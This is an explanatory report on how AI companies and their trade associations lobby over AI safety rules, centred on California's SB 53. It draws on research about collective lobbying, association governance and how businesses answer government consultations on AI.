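# Trade Associations and Individual Companies in the Making of AI Safety Rules

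## Who speaks for the AI industry when safety rules are written?

AI companies try to influence safety rules by writing to legislators and officials in their own name and by paying dues to trade associations, which represent an industry to government. A company and its trade association can take opposite positions on the same bill. In September 2025 the California legislature was close to a final vote on SB 53, which would require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, among the supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer & Communications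 Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet, a network of technology executives, opposed it unless legislators amended it. TechNet has welcomed Anthropic as a member.

But Anthropic is not a typical company. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway*, calls it the odd one out in nearly every AI policy fight. The committee recorded no position on SB 53 from Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, which are also frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models). Its list includes any views they had on the bill only to the extent that an association spoke for them.

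### The bodies and their AI members

The broadest groups, the US Chamber of Commerce and CalChamber, represent businesses in every trade. Most of their members buy AI systems rather than build them.

Technology associations have a narrower focus, but they still cover much more than AI. CCIA, founded in 1972, lobbies in the United States, the EU and Britain, and calls itself a unified voice for the digital sector. NetChoice's *About Us* credits light-touch regulation for the internet's success. The two groups have also gone to court together to challenge the content moderation laws of Florida and Texas. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) represents 80 companies, its senior vice president Flynn (2026) says in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*. DigitalEurope does similar work in Brussels, and its members include national associations as well as companies.

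TechNet's members include finance, transport, energy and venture capital firms as well as AI companies. OpenAI is a member, and executives from Google and Amazon sit on its executive council. Cohere, which builds AI models for businesses, joined in 2024. Axios (2024) reported at the time that growing companies want such groups partly to fight off bills they dislike. BSA, an association of business software makers, counted Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI among its members in July 2026, but not Anthropic, Google or Meta. BSA wants frontier safety rules limited to material national security risks, under one national standard.

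Some groups take company money but deny that the companies control them. In the National Law Review profile *Chamber of Progress*, the group of that name describes itself as a center-left coalition whose corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions. It also says it does not speak for individual partners. A partner can therefore disown any of the group's statements, but it can also withdraw its funding if it objects to them strongly enough.

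Open-source alliances form around the practice of publishing models so that anyone can run and modify them. IBM, Meta, Intel, Sony and Dell launched the AI Alliance with universities and startups in December 2023. Fortune (2023) interpreted this as an attempt to challenge the dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. In 2024 the AI Alliance called for a veto of SB 1047, California's earlier and stricter frontier AI bill, arguing that it would burden open-source development and make startups more dependent on proprietary systems. The AI Alliance has since created a separate trade association to advocate for open-source AI, in which a firm's say over the common position depends on what it pays. Platinum members get a seat on the policy steering committee, gold members get a vote for the policy committee, and silver members get neither.

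Technical forums do research and engineering. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum publishes technical reports, awards research grants and sets up arrangements for sharing information about threats. The Agentic AI Foundation looks after shared software for AI agents. An Anthropic employee chairs its technical committee, on which Amazon's cloud division, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also have seats.

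Arranged by developer, the ties look like this. The table gives a minimum, since a company may belong to other bodies as well.

| Developer | Associations and alliances | Technical forums |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | TechNet | Frontier Model Forum, AAIF |
| Anthropic | TechNet; ITI until September 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, AAIF |
| Google | TechNet, ITI | Frontier Model Forum, AAIF |
| Meta | AI Alliance | Frontier Model Forum |
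| Microsoft | BSA | Frontier Model Forum, AAIF |
| OpenAI | TechNet, ITI, BSA | Frontier Model Forum, AAIF |

OpenAI's dues could thus stand behind three letters on one bill while its own name appears on none.

Trade associations tend to overstate how much of the industry they speak for. In 2026 CCIA, ITI, TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association filed a brief in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk. TechNet described the four as part of a coalition "representing the entire technology sector". That September Anthropic left ITI. The association had asked Congress to strip three bills on the export of chips and chipmaking tools from the annual defence policy bill, and Anthropic supported all three. In a statement to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an ITI spokesperson defended the request as the "broad consensus position" of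 the membership, which also includes Google, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. That consensus evidently did not include Anthropic, which cared a great deal about the issue. However, the dispute was about chips, so it doesn't show what ITI's members think about testing or audits.

### Four places where rules take shape

Industry influences AI safety rules through legislatures, government consultations, the drafting of codes of practice, and standards bodies. The records from these settings differ most in how easily outsiders can tie a lobbying position to a particular company.

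Lobbyists in a legislature seek amendments, votes or a veto. Much of the evidence survives, including successive versions of the bill, letters, and lists of supporters and opponents. Lobbying disclosures add spending totals, which are better evidence of how hard a group lobbied than of what it wanted. Even a public list can leave a company's position unclear. When Senator Ted Cruz put forward a federal AI framework and the SANDBOX Act, a bill to let AI companies seek waivers from federal rules, the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* had 25 entries. They included Meta, Microsoft and two associations, ITI and TechNet, but not Google or OpenAI. A reader cannot tell whether Google and OpenAI wanted the framework or merely let the two associations endorse it.

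A consultation is a government's formal request for written views on a planned rule. Governments often publish the responses, which researchers can compare because respondents face the same questions. In *AI regulation in the European Union* (2024), Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith analysed 505 submissions to a consultation that the European Commission held in 2020, a year before it proposed the EU's AI Act. Every type of respondent, including business, supported some regulation. Businesses worried less about the downsides of AI than other respondents, such as NGOs and research institutes, and preferred laxer rules. The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. These findings don't show whether companies and their associations differ, because Tallberg and colleagues group both as "business actors", assuming that companies pursue profit directly and associations pursue it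 for their members.

A code of practice sets out how firms can meet a legal duty. The EU has a voluntary one for general-purpose AI models, which independent experts drafted in several rounds with comments from companies, associations and civil society. Anyone can compare the published drafts to see what changed, but not who asked for each change. The list of signatories shows which companies accepted the final code. Associations have no models to which they could apply the code, so their role ends with the drafting.

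Technical standards are specifications agreed in a standards body, and a law may accept them as a way to show compliance. Company engineers do much of the drafting, often in closed committees, and the public record may be little more than a list of participants. The AI consortium of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does related work on guidelines and measurement. NIST lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members, along with BSA, ITI and the Frontier Model Forum. Such lists show who could take part, but not who argued for what.

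### Weaker or stronger than what?

A safety provision is a duty, such as testing, audits, incident reporting or whistleblower protection, that is meant to prevent serious harm from AI. Dilution is a change that narrows such a duty, makes it optional, delays it or weakens its enforcement. Strengthening is a change that widens the duty, makes it binding or improves its enforcement. People who disagree about an association's effect may be measuring these changes from different starting points.

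The easiest way to gauge the effect of lobbying is to compare a bill's text from before the lobbying with a later draft and look for what became weaker. But legislators change bills for many reasons, and a sponsor who expects opposition may have already softened the first draft.

Comparing an association's position with what its members ask for individually better shows the association's own contribution. If members accept audits in their own letters but the joint letter rejects them, the collective position is weaker than the members' own. This comparison is possible only when members write their own letters, and the committee's record on SB 53 contains none from most frontier developers.

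Measuring a trade association's influence, in roughly the ordinary sense of the word, means comparing what legislators adopted with what they would have adopted if the association had stayed silent. Researchers can't observe the latter, so they have to infer it from similar bills, the timing of amendments or the accounts of people who were present.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required AI developers to hire third-party auditors to assess their compliance. An earlier version of SB 53 also required independent audits, but only from 2030. Amendments removed that requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that this and a dozen other changes responded to "opposition concerns", but it did not say which opponent had raised which concern.

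Removing the audits weakened the bill compared with its earlier text, because a binding outside check disappeared. But the associations did not ask for weaker rules on audits than Anthropic, the developer that wrote alone. In its letter of support, Anthropic prefers disclosure to "prescriptive technical mandates" and does not ask for audits. In their joint letter, as the committee reproduced it, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet object to penalties, reporting deadlines and whistleblower rules, and do not mention audits either. This is thin evidence, because the joint letter responds to the amended bill, which no longer included audits, and Anthropic's letter also describes a bill without them.

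If the associations had stayed silent, the bill's author might still have dropped the audit requirement to secure the governor's signature. In that case their opposition changed nothing, but otherwise it may have kept the requirement out of California law. Deciding between these requires a guess about what the governor would have signed, and there is some reason to think the requirement could have survived. In the parts of his SB 1047 veto message that the committee quotes, Newsom complained that SB 1047 singled out the largest models and ignored how people use them, but he did not complain about audits. The expert group he then convened stressed independent evaluation.

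### Two claims about associations

Critics argue that trade associations weaken rules to what their most reluctant members will accept. In their account, association staff depend on dues and dislike public splits, so they look for a position that won't make any member leave. A member that expects audits to be expensive will object loudly, while a member that could live with audits has little reason to fight for them, so the association's position ends up close to the objector's. A joint letter also spares each company the embarrassment of requesting a weaker rule under its own name. Anthropic's departure from ITI fits part of this account, because the member that wanted the stricter law left and the association kept its position.

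The argument assumes that reluctant members can block a position, a power the Chamber of Progress does not give its partners. It also assumes that some members would ask for more if they wrote alone. If they are just as reluctant on their own, the association does not weaken what they ask for.

Defenders of trade associations argue that these groups bring a whole sector under rules that individual companies would evade or write to suit themselves. A company lobbying alone can seek an exemption tailored to its size or business model, or propose duties that it already meets but its rivals do not. An association that includes those rivals has to find terms they can all accept. In the joint letter on SB 53, for example, the associations objected that the bill's main duties applied only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and asked that the duties depend on the model's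 risk, regardless of the developer's size. A sceptic may answer that widening a bill is also an effective way to increase opposition to it.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 can also be read in two ways. The company wrote that the bill would formalise practices it already followed, and that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back on safety. Such a rule requires little change from its advocate but binds firms that do less. Suspicion of companies that draft their own rules surfaced again in October 2026, when a backlash against Anthropic's leaked AI bill put the company on the defensive (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*).

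Either route can end in regulatory capture, where an industry steers its own rules to its benefit and against the public interest. When four developers founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, a commentator named Fagan told Fortune (2023) that policymakers, not companies or nonprofits, are responsible for keeping industry's advice from turning into lax rules that the industry has virtually co-written.

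If the critics are right, we should expect associations to ask in their letters for weaker duties than most members ask for alone, and members who want stricter rules to dissent or quit. If the defenders are right, we should expect associations to accept duties that some of their members tried to avoid on their own.

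## Why would a company lobby through an association instead of alone?

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI can afford their own lobbyists, but they also pay dues to associations that lobby for them. Their reasons bear on whether associations weaken safety rules, because a company that joins to share costs wants something different from its association than one that joins to hide an unpopular demand. Most research on this choice concerns trade and climate policy, so any lesson for AI is an inference.

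### Sharing the cost

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that groups with a common interest often fail to act on it. Suppose that ten equal companies would each save $1 million if legislators dropped an audit requirement, and that a $2 million lobbying campaign would certainly succeed. Together they would spend $2 million to save $10 million, but a company that paid for the whole campaign would spend $2 million to save $1 million. Each would rather let the others pay, because even companies that paid nothing would be free of the requirement. If all ten reason this way, nobody lobbies. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

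In the dictionary entry *collective action*, Olson (2008) names two conditions under which groups can overcome the free-rider problem. One is that the group is small. If only two companies split the same $10 million saving, either would gain $3 million by funding the campaign alone. Each would also notice what the other does, so they could bargain over how to share the cost. The other condition is that the group has "selective incentives", rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. Associations of doctors and lawyers, for example, offer publications, certification, referrals and insurance. In his book, Olson concludes that large lobbying organisations owe their membership and power to such services, and that their lobbying is a by-product.

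Companies of different sizes share the cost of lobbying unequally. If a rule change would save one company $5.5 million and nine others $500,000 each, the big one would pay for the campaign even if nobody else contributed, and the other nine would benefit for free. Olson calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

This theory explains who pays for lobbying better than it explains why a large company would use an association. A company with enough at stake to fund a campaign could hire lobbyists itself. An association may help it recover some of the cost from others, but for the richest AI companies that is a weak reason to give up control over the message.

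### One tariff or many

*Competition and Political Organization* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2011) found that competitive American industries with many producers do more joint lobbying than other industries, even though free riding should be worst among them. US law makes lobbyists report who pays them, how much, and on which issues, so Bombardini and Trebbi could isolate spending on trade policy. They matched 3,448 companies and associations to industries by hand and calculated what share of each industry's spending from 1999 to 2001 came from individual companies.

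In roughly 40 to 55 percent of industries, individual companies did more than 90 percent of the lobbying spending, and in another 15 to 20 percent, associations did. Companies were more likely to lobby alone where the four largest producers made more of the output and where buyers could not easily replace one product with another. Individual companies' share of the spending was a modest 4 to 6 or so percentage points higher in industries with hard-to-replace products than in those with moderately or highly replaceable ones. The gap was 18 to 28 points in the statistical model's estimate of the underlying tendency to lobby alone, which can fall below 0 percent or rise above 100.

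Bombardini and Trebbi explain the pattern with a model of two domestic producers, each competing with a foreign maker of the same product. A tariff lets a domestic producer raise its price up to the foreign rival's cost plus the tariff. Each producer can lobby alone for a tariff on its own product or jointly for a tariff on both. If the products are very different, a producer that wins its own tariff can charge more and keep its customers. If they are close substitutes, customers switch to the other domestic product, whose price has not changed, so the producer does better when both prices rise. Joint lobbying still suffers from free riding, because each producer ignores the other's gain when it decides how much to contribute.

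These two effects balance at a threshold. Let *s* measure how replaceable the products are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), and let *w* be the weight the government puts on public welfare relative to the services lobbyists provide. The producers lobby alone when *s* is below (*w*/(1 + *w*))² and together when *s* is above that threshold. The threshold is 0.25 when *w* = 1 and about 0.56 when *w* = 3. A government that cares more about the public takes more lobbying to persuade, so free riding does more damage and joint lobbying is rarer.

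A company may have more reason to lobby alone for an exemption from a safety rule when its rivals sell close substitutes, the reverse of what happens with tariffs. A tariff helps a company by raising the price it can charge, whereas an exemption from audits, for example, lowers its costs while its rivals' costs stay the same. If buyers switch easily, the exempt company can undercut its rivals and take their customers.

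*New Evidence for the Theory of Groups* finds that concentrated industries are more likely than competitive ones to have politically active associations. This can be reconciled with Bombardini and Trebbi's findings, because it concerns whether an association is active at all, while theirs concern how much of an industry's money goes through one. A concentrated industry could have an active association and companies that spend even more on their own. *Vanguards of globalization* (2019) supports this reading. It argues that because a few American companies capture most of the gains from trade, they find it easier to lobby, both individually and collectively, than the companies that oppose trade.

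### Hiding an unpopular demand

A company may also lobby through an association to protect its reputation. In 2020, when the EU was debating stricter limits on exhaust emissions, Volkswagen made no public statement on the proposal and let its German and European associations do the lobbying. Bosch, which makes car parts, lobbied under its own name, although Volkswagen had more than twice as many lobbyists in Brussels. *Collective irresponsibility* (Toenshoff, 2026) attributes the difference to reputation. Volkswagen sells cars to the public and its shares trade on the stock market, while Bosch belongs to a foundation and a family, and its parts business does not sell directly to retail consumers. Neither cost nor market structure explains Volkswagen's choice. A year later, when the EU considered phasing out combustion engines, Volkswagen argued for strict limits in its own name. By then it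 had set itself ambitious targets for electric cars.

Toenshoff theorizes that companies move unpopular positions into associations to make those positions less attributable, meaning harder for outsiders to tie to a particular company. Outsiders can't tell which members supported the association's position, and even if they blame every member equally, no company loses ground to its competitors. The association has little reputation to protect because its income comes from members, some of whom value its willingness to say what they would rather not say themselves.

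The theory also predicts what happens when members disagree. Toenshoff, who interviewed association representatives, treats an association's position as an average of its members' preferences, weighted by the effort each puts into influencing it. A member with a popular view gets public credit for speaking on its own but not for arguing inside the association, so members with unpopular views have more reason to put their effort there. The association may therefore move toward the less popular view, or take no strong position if both sides push hard. In 2024, for example, the association Airlines for Europe wanted the EU to weaken its monitoring of flights' non-CO2 climate effects, while its members Ryanair and easyJet campaigned for comprehensive monitoring.

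The theory covers only companies large enough to lobby both alone and inside an association. Small members often join for services such as insurance and leave the politics to others.

To test it, Toenshoff used ratings from InfluenceMap, an NGO that scores the climate lobbying of more than 450 large companies and their associations from 0 to 100. About 38 percent of the companies were consumer-facing, meaning that they earn at least a quarter of their revenue from products that consumers can identify and buy from a competitor instead. The amount by which a company's own score exceeded its associations' was about 7 points larger for consumer-facing companies than for others, or about 5 points larger within the same sector. In the supplement to *Collective Irresponsibility*, Apple scores 86 for its own lobbying and 64 for its associations'.

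The gap had two sources. When a company and its associations both took a position on a topic, such as carbon taxes, the company's position was greener in 72 percent of cases if it sold to consumers and in 63 percent if it did not. Companies also chose when to stay silent. When associations took clearly anti-climate positions, consumer-facing companies said nothing in about 33.5 percent of cases, compared with 26 percent for other companies. When associations took clearly pro-climate positions, consumer-facing companies said nothing in only 4 percent of cases, compared with 10.5 percent for other companies.

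These figures fit the theory but don't prove that reputation caused the pattern. Consumer pressure can't easily explain the 63 percent, since those companies have no retail customers to offend. Toenshoff suggests that investors and employees may care too. The pattern may also arise because associations speak for many smaller and more reluctant companies that InfluenceMap doesn't rate.

### Do customers punish companies for lobbying?

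Toenshoff then ran a survey experiment with 3,638 people in Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands to see how consumers react. Everyone read about aviation emissions and two measures the EU was considering, a tax on jet fuel and tighter emissions trading. A control group read nothing about lobbying. The other groups read that one or more of three organizations had lobbied: an airline against the measures, an airline for them, and Airlines for Europe, also against them. Respondents then made four choices between flights on the two airlines. The prices were equal in one choice, and the opposing airline was €4, €8 or €30 cheaper in the others. They also chose between each airline and a slower train at the same price.

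The table gives the change, relative to the control group, in how often respondents picked the airline that supported climate measures over the one that opposed them.

| Whose lobbying respondents read about | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Opposing airline | +28 |
| Supporting airline | +28 |
| Both airlines | +38 |
| Association | +2 (not statistically significant) |
| Association and opposing airline | +21 |
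| Association and supporting airline | +30 |
| Association and both airlines | +36 |

The near-zero result for the association is partly built into the design, because those respondents had nothing to tell the two airlines apart. It is more informative that they didn't switch to the train. They rated both airlines' flights about half a point less attractive on a ten-point scale, so they assigned some blame, but in the combined sample this did not change whether they flew. In Italy, however, people who read about the association were 9 to 10 percentage points less likely to choose an airline over the train. With four countries and several outcomes to compare, that could be chance.

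Lobbying through an association protects a company much less once a competitor openly takes the popular side, because the competitor can still win customers that way. When one airline openly lobbied for the measures, respondents moved toward it by 30 points even if the other airline had said nothing and only the association had opposed them. The other airline would have lost about 6 points more if it had also opposed the measures openly.

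Real customers would probably react much less than the survey respondents did. The respondents made hypothetical purchases right after reading about lobbying that most people never hear about, and Toenshoff expects smaller effects outside the survey. Companies may still act on fear of a backlash. One association representative told Toenshoff that member companies were "terrified" of how consumers and investors might respond.

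### How an association combines its members' wishes

An invented example shows what the weighted average implies. Five equally active members of an association want a safety rule of a certain strictness, on a scale from 0 (no duties) to 100. One wants 80 and the other four want 30. If *x* is the strictness each member wants and *e* its effort, the association asks for

(*e*₁*x*₁ + … + *e*₅*x*₅) / (*e*₁ + … + *e*₅).

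If all five members put in equal effort, the association's position is (80 + 30 + 30 + 30 + 30) / 5 = 40. If the strict member leaves, as Anthropic left ITI, the position falls to 30, even though no remaining company has changed its mind. If the strict member stays but halves its effort because it prefers to lobby alone, the position falls to about 36, and if it doubles its effort, the position rises to about 47.

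The example also shows how outsiders can misjudge an association. The association's position of 40 is the average of what its five members want. But if the strict member publishes a letter asking for 80 and the other four stay silent, someone who compares the public letters may conclude that the association has halved what its members want. If reluctant companies keep quiet to protect their reputations, associations will appear to dilute their members' positions more than they do.

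Other decision rules give different results. If every member must consent, and members accept any safety rule no stricter than the one they want, the member that wants the weakest rule sets the association's position. Under a majority vote, the member whose preference is in the middle sets it.

| What the members want | Average, equal effort | Majority vote | Every member must consent |
|---|---|---|---|
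| 80, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 30, 30, 30, 30 (strict member gone) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 80, 80, 80, 80, 30 | 70 | 80 | 30 |

In the last row, one reluctant company brings four willing ones down to 30, which is the situation critics of associations have in mind. This requires the reluctant company to have something close to a veto. Under an average or a majority vote, a lone objector has much less effect, so a weak association position mostly reflects members who want weak rules.

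A consent rule can also keep the association silent. If the strict member refuses to sign anything far below 80, the five have no common position. That member then has a good reason to stay, because if it left, the other four could ask for 30.

Real associations seem to mix these rules. Albareda Sanz and Fraussen, in *The representative capacity of European umbrella groups*, interviewed the leaders of more than thirty EU-level groups, including business federations, NGOs and consumer organisations. When members disagree, leaders first try to reconcile them in private. If that fails, one leader said, the group either deletes the disputed point from its response or reports both views. Deletion gives members a kind of veto over requests for either weaker or stricter rules. Leaders also tend to treat silence as approval, which favours members with enough staff to read every draft. One leader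 estimated that these make up 30 to 40 percent of the membership and are mostly the larger or richer members.

### Who runs the association?

The effort each member makes depends partly on its size. In *One Voice, But Whose Voice?*, Barnett (2013) tracked 148 major trade associations over time and found that their spending rose when the profits of the four largest companies in the industry fell, but did not follow the profitability of the industry as a whole. Barnett infers that large companies control what associations work on and may use them for their own ends. A more innocent explanation, based on Olson's theory, is that the largest companies pay for more of the lobbying because they have the most to gain from it. Either way, the spending doesn't show whether large members wanted stricter or weaker rules than small ones.

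*Who Governs the Business Association?* (Egerod, Libgober and Thieme, 2026) examines how 112 American associations make decisions, using their bylaws or founding documents. Nearly half gave every member one vote, and about another fifth gave an equal vote to every full member but none to categories such as associates. A tenth gave more votes to members that were bigger or paid more. In 6 percent, the board chose its own successors and ordinary members had no vote. The researchers had requested documents from 328 associations, and those that didn't provide them may differ, so these shares describe only the sample.

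Dues and board seats were less evenly distributed than votes. Of roughly 1,000 associations with data on dues, 87 percent charged members different amounts, and the top rate was typically almost four times the lowest. Among publicly traded companies, those with a seat on an association's board had about eight and a half times the assets of others in their industry. They were also 25 percentage points more likely to lobby the federal government themselves, which is evidence against the idea that associations mainly serve companies that can't lobby alone.

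Board seats seem to give some companies influence over whether an association lobbies. Egerod and colleagues found that when a company that lobbies joined a board, the association became more likely to lobby as well. The effect came mostly from large companies, and from associations where some companies kept a seat for years. Unequal dues made no clear difference in the main analysis. The study gives good reason to think that large members steer associations. But like Barnett's study, it measured whether an association lobbied, not what it asked for, so it provides no evidence that large members steer associations toward weaker rules.

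Powerful members can also decide who belongs. In 2017 the board of the Financial Services Roundtable, which lobbied for large American financial companies, limited membership to two payment networks and banks with at least $25 billion in assets. Thirty-seven companies had to leave, including the insurer State Farm, whose chief executive was next in line to chair the association. In the invented example, the four reluctant members could likewise get from 40 to 30 by expelling the strict one.

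### The case for associations

A company may also use an association because officials want to hear from associations. In *Associations matter*, Grossman and Woll (2007) argue that associations combine the interests of a whole sector and carry information between companies and governments. When the European Commission drafts a law, it wants to know which national governments are likely to block it, and a national association can report what that country's industry thinks. The association also tells its members what is happening in Brussels, so they don't have to follow every proposal themselves.

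Grossman and Woll searched press reports on 14 EU policy issues for lobbying by 136 large companies and 115 associations. On seven of the issues, more than one large company lobbied individually. In four of those seven, the companies worked in international markets and lobbied alongside active national and European associations. On two issues with mainly national markets, the services directive and consumer credit, the large companies left the lobbying to active national associations. Grossman and Woll conclude that these companies felt represented by their associations.

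That conclusion is hard to separate from Toenshoff's, because a company stays out of the newspapers whether it trusts its association or hides behind it. Grossman and Woll themselves suspect that companies were hiding in one case, an EU clean air initiative, because companies do not like to be seen opposing environmental protection.

Joint lobbying may also get better results. In an earlier version of their paper, Bombardini and Trebbi found that industries that lobbied through associations obtained more trade protection than those whose companies mostly lobbied alone, though they left open why. A company that expects joint lobbying to work better on safety rules too has a reason to join an association even if it has nothing to hide.

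Defenders also claim that associations can commit laggards to rules they would resist on their own. *Business Collective Action* (Buchanan, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 99 empirical studies, includes private rules for entire industries among the things companies achieve together. Such rules affect companies that had no part in making them. The review also distinguishes collective action that reflects the interests of all participants from action controlled by a few companies or a governing organisation. Control by a few companies does not necessarily weaken the rules, because those companies may be the ones that want stricter rules.

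An association could use what Olson calls selective incentives to hold lagging members to a rule. If it offers certification, shared threat information or cheaper insurance, it can withhold these benefits from members that fall short. Toenshoff's theory suggests that endorsing the rule would also put pressure on reluctant companies, because they could no longer hide behind the association and would have to object in their own names or keep quiet.

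Leaders sometimes overrule reluctant members, as Egerod and colleagues show with the US Chamber of Commerce. In 1962 its board backed President Kennedy's bill to lower trade barriers, although many members wanted protection from imports. Delegates at the annual meeting twice voted down the board's statement of its position. The statement passed on a third vote, as opponents complained that the room was half empty. The Chamber then helped the bill through Congress, while the National Association of Manufacturers took no position. The Chamber's leaders could overrule members because its rules allowed repeated votes and did not require unanimity. But leaders with that much freedom could just as easily have led a willing membership to oppose a bill.

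### What should we expect from AI companies?

None of this research was about AI safety rules, so the predictions below are inferences. They assume that a handful of companies develop frontier models, that several of them sell directly to the public, and that users can switch between products fairly easily.

According to Olson's theory, each frontier developer has enough at stake to lobby even if nobody else pays. We should therefore see a lot of lobbying, both individual and collective, with the largest companies paying most of the cost and smaller AI companies benefiting for free. The theory doesn't predict whether companies will ask for stricter rules when they lobby alone than when they lobby together.

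Bombardini and Trebbi's findings point toward individual lobbying, because the AI sector is concentrated. Their tariff model points toward joint lobbying if customers see the leading AI models as interchangeable, but the value of a private exemption would still give each company a reason to lobby alone. Companies would plausibly lobby alone over clauses that treat them differently from their rivals, such as size thresholds or special terms for open models, and leave to associations the changes that help all of them, such as later deadlines or lower fines.

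Toenshoff's theory makes the most specific prediction. A developer with many retail customers would support popular safety provisions in its own name and stay silent when its associations oppose them. A developer that sells mainly to other businesses would be more willing to object openly. This prediction depends on the public favouring the provision and hearing about the lobbying, which is more likely for a bill in the headlines than for a clause in a technical standard. Evidence that consumer-facing developers often oppose popular safety rules in their own names would count against the theory.

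The research on governance suggests that an association's board and dues are a better guide to who influences it than its membership list. In a broad technology association, companies as large as Google or Microsoft probably have more influence over a position on AI than a smaller company that only develops AI. Banks, retailers and other big buyers of AI may have as much influence as the developers, and they may care more about their own liability than about how a developer tests its models.

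Grossman and Woll's results suggest that AI companies will lobby on their own as well as through their associations, because they sell in international markets. If the associations mainly combine their members' views, the companies' own requests should be close to those of the associations. If the associations let companies pursue unpopular positions without being publicly tied to them, the companies should call for stricter rules in public than the associations do, or say nothing. Since silence is consistent with both explanations, the most useful evidence comes from companies that answer the same questions as their associations, or whose private lobbying later becomes public.

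## How do associations and companies answer government consultations?

Researchers have analysed thousands of responses to government consultations on AI in the United States and the EU. They have found that associations and companies differ clearly in the evidence they cite, but have learned much less about which of them wants stricter rules. None of the studies compares a company with the associations it belongs to.

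Many companies answer consultations themselves. *Lost in Translation* (2025) counted 106 companies and 30 business and trade associations among the respondents to an Australian consultation on AI. These counts are a poor measure of how much each route matters, because one association may speak for hundreds of members.

### Who cites what in the United States

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the evidence that commenters submitted to federal agencies. They searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "frontier model". From 208 results, they kept 40 dockets (agencies' files on a proposed rule or a request for information) that were closely related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. These dockets came from ten agencies and held 13,698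 comments. The team kept 2,664 of them after removing near-identical campaign letters, unreadable files and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals.

The team sorted commenters into six types: companies, trade associations and coalitions, civil society organisations, universities, government bodies and individuals. An AI tool matched each organisation to a standard industry code, which the team then mapped to one of the types. The tool got 84 percent right on a test set of 100. The team kept only the higher-confidence matches and classified the remaining 54 organisations by hand, but some associations may still be misclassified as companies, or companies as associations. "Company" here means any business that comments on AI, so frontier developers are a small part of the group.

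A second AI model extracted the citations, and the researchers checked its results against 101 comments that people had annotated. The researchers divided the cited sources into research articles, legal sources such as statutes and regulations, government resources, and websites.

Long comments cite more sources than short ones, and some organisations cite heavily whenever they write. To allow for this, Tran and colleagues estimated a regression of roughly this form:

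log(expected citations) = *a* + *b* + *c* × (log word count − its average) + *u* + *v*

Here *a* is the baseline for companies, *b* is the difference between another type of commenter and that baseline, and *c* is the effect of length. The terms *u* and *v* account for differences between individual organisations and between dockets. For companies *b* is zero, and a comment of typical length has about 4 citations. For associations *b* is 0.51. Because the equation is in logarithms, an association's comment of the same length has *e* to the power of 0.51, or 1.67, times as many citations, which is about 6.7.

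| Type of source | Associations' citations relative to companies' | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 |
| Legal sources | 3.33 | 2.07 to 5.36 |
| Government resources | 2.29 | 1.52 to 3.44 |
| Websites | 1.73 | 1.17 to 2.56 |
| Research articles | 1.13 | 0.73 to 1.77 |

The multiple for legal sources is large but starts from a small number, since companies cited 94 percent fewer legal sources than they did websites. For research articles, the interval includes 1, so the study finds no clear difference. In total citations, associations did not differ statistically from universities, civil society organisations or government bodies, and companies were ahead only of individuals.

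In these dockets, companies supplied less documented evidence than most other commenters. This counts against one version of regulatory capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. However, companies may supply such evidence in private meetings, where citations can't be counted.

Only 7 of the 443 research papers that associations cited (1.6 percent) had an author from the association, compared with 15.6 percent for companies, probably because few associations publish research papers. When Tran and colleagues also counted commenters' own websites, about half of company comments contained a self-citation, and the rate did not differ reliably between types of commenter. An association that cites a member's paper does not count as citing itself, so the measure doesn't show how often associations pass on their members' research.

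### A division of labour?

Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and associations divide the work. Companies rely on informal sources and their own standing, while their associations argue in the legal and regulatory terms that agencies use. This would make sense if members share costs, as Olson's theory suggests, because ten companies that object to the same rule need only one good legal analysis.

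But the study compares companies in general with associations in general. It doesn't test whether a company cites less law when its own association has filed in the same docket, as a division of labour would predict. The pattern could also arise because associations employ more lawyers, or because many of the companies are small businesses with no policy staff. The regression adjusts for comment length but not for company size.

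The citation counts also don't show who wanted stricter rules, because Tran and colleagues studied how associations argue without examining the context in which commenters cited sources. An association might cite a statute to show that an agency must require testing, that existing law already requires it, or that the agency has no power to require it. Each would add one legal citation to the total.

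### Measuring strictness in the EU

The European Commission's 2020 consultation gives a more direct measure. Respondents rated, from 1 to 5, the importance of mandatory requirements in six areas: training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and clear liability and safety rules. Tallberg and colleagues averaged the six ratings and estimated scores of 4.18 for business, 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for NGOs. Technology businesses scored 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

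Even businesses therefore rated mandatory requirements as important, but respondents may have disagreed more sharply than the ratings show about what the requirements should be. A respondent could give "clear liability rules" the top score and still want lenient rules. In the same consultation, CCIA's European branch wrote that strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not at fault, "would have a chilling effect on innovation". DigitalEurope warned against burdensome requirements for companies that serve markets worldwide.

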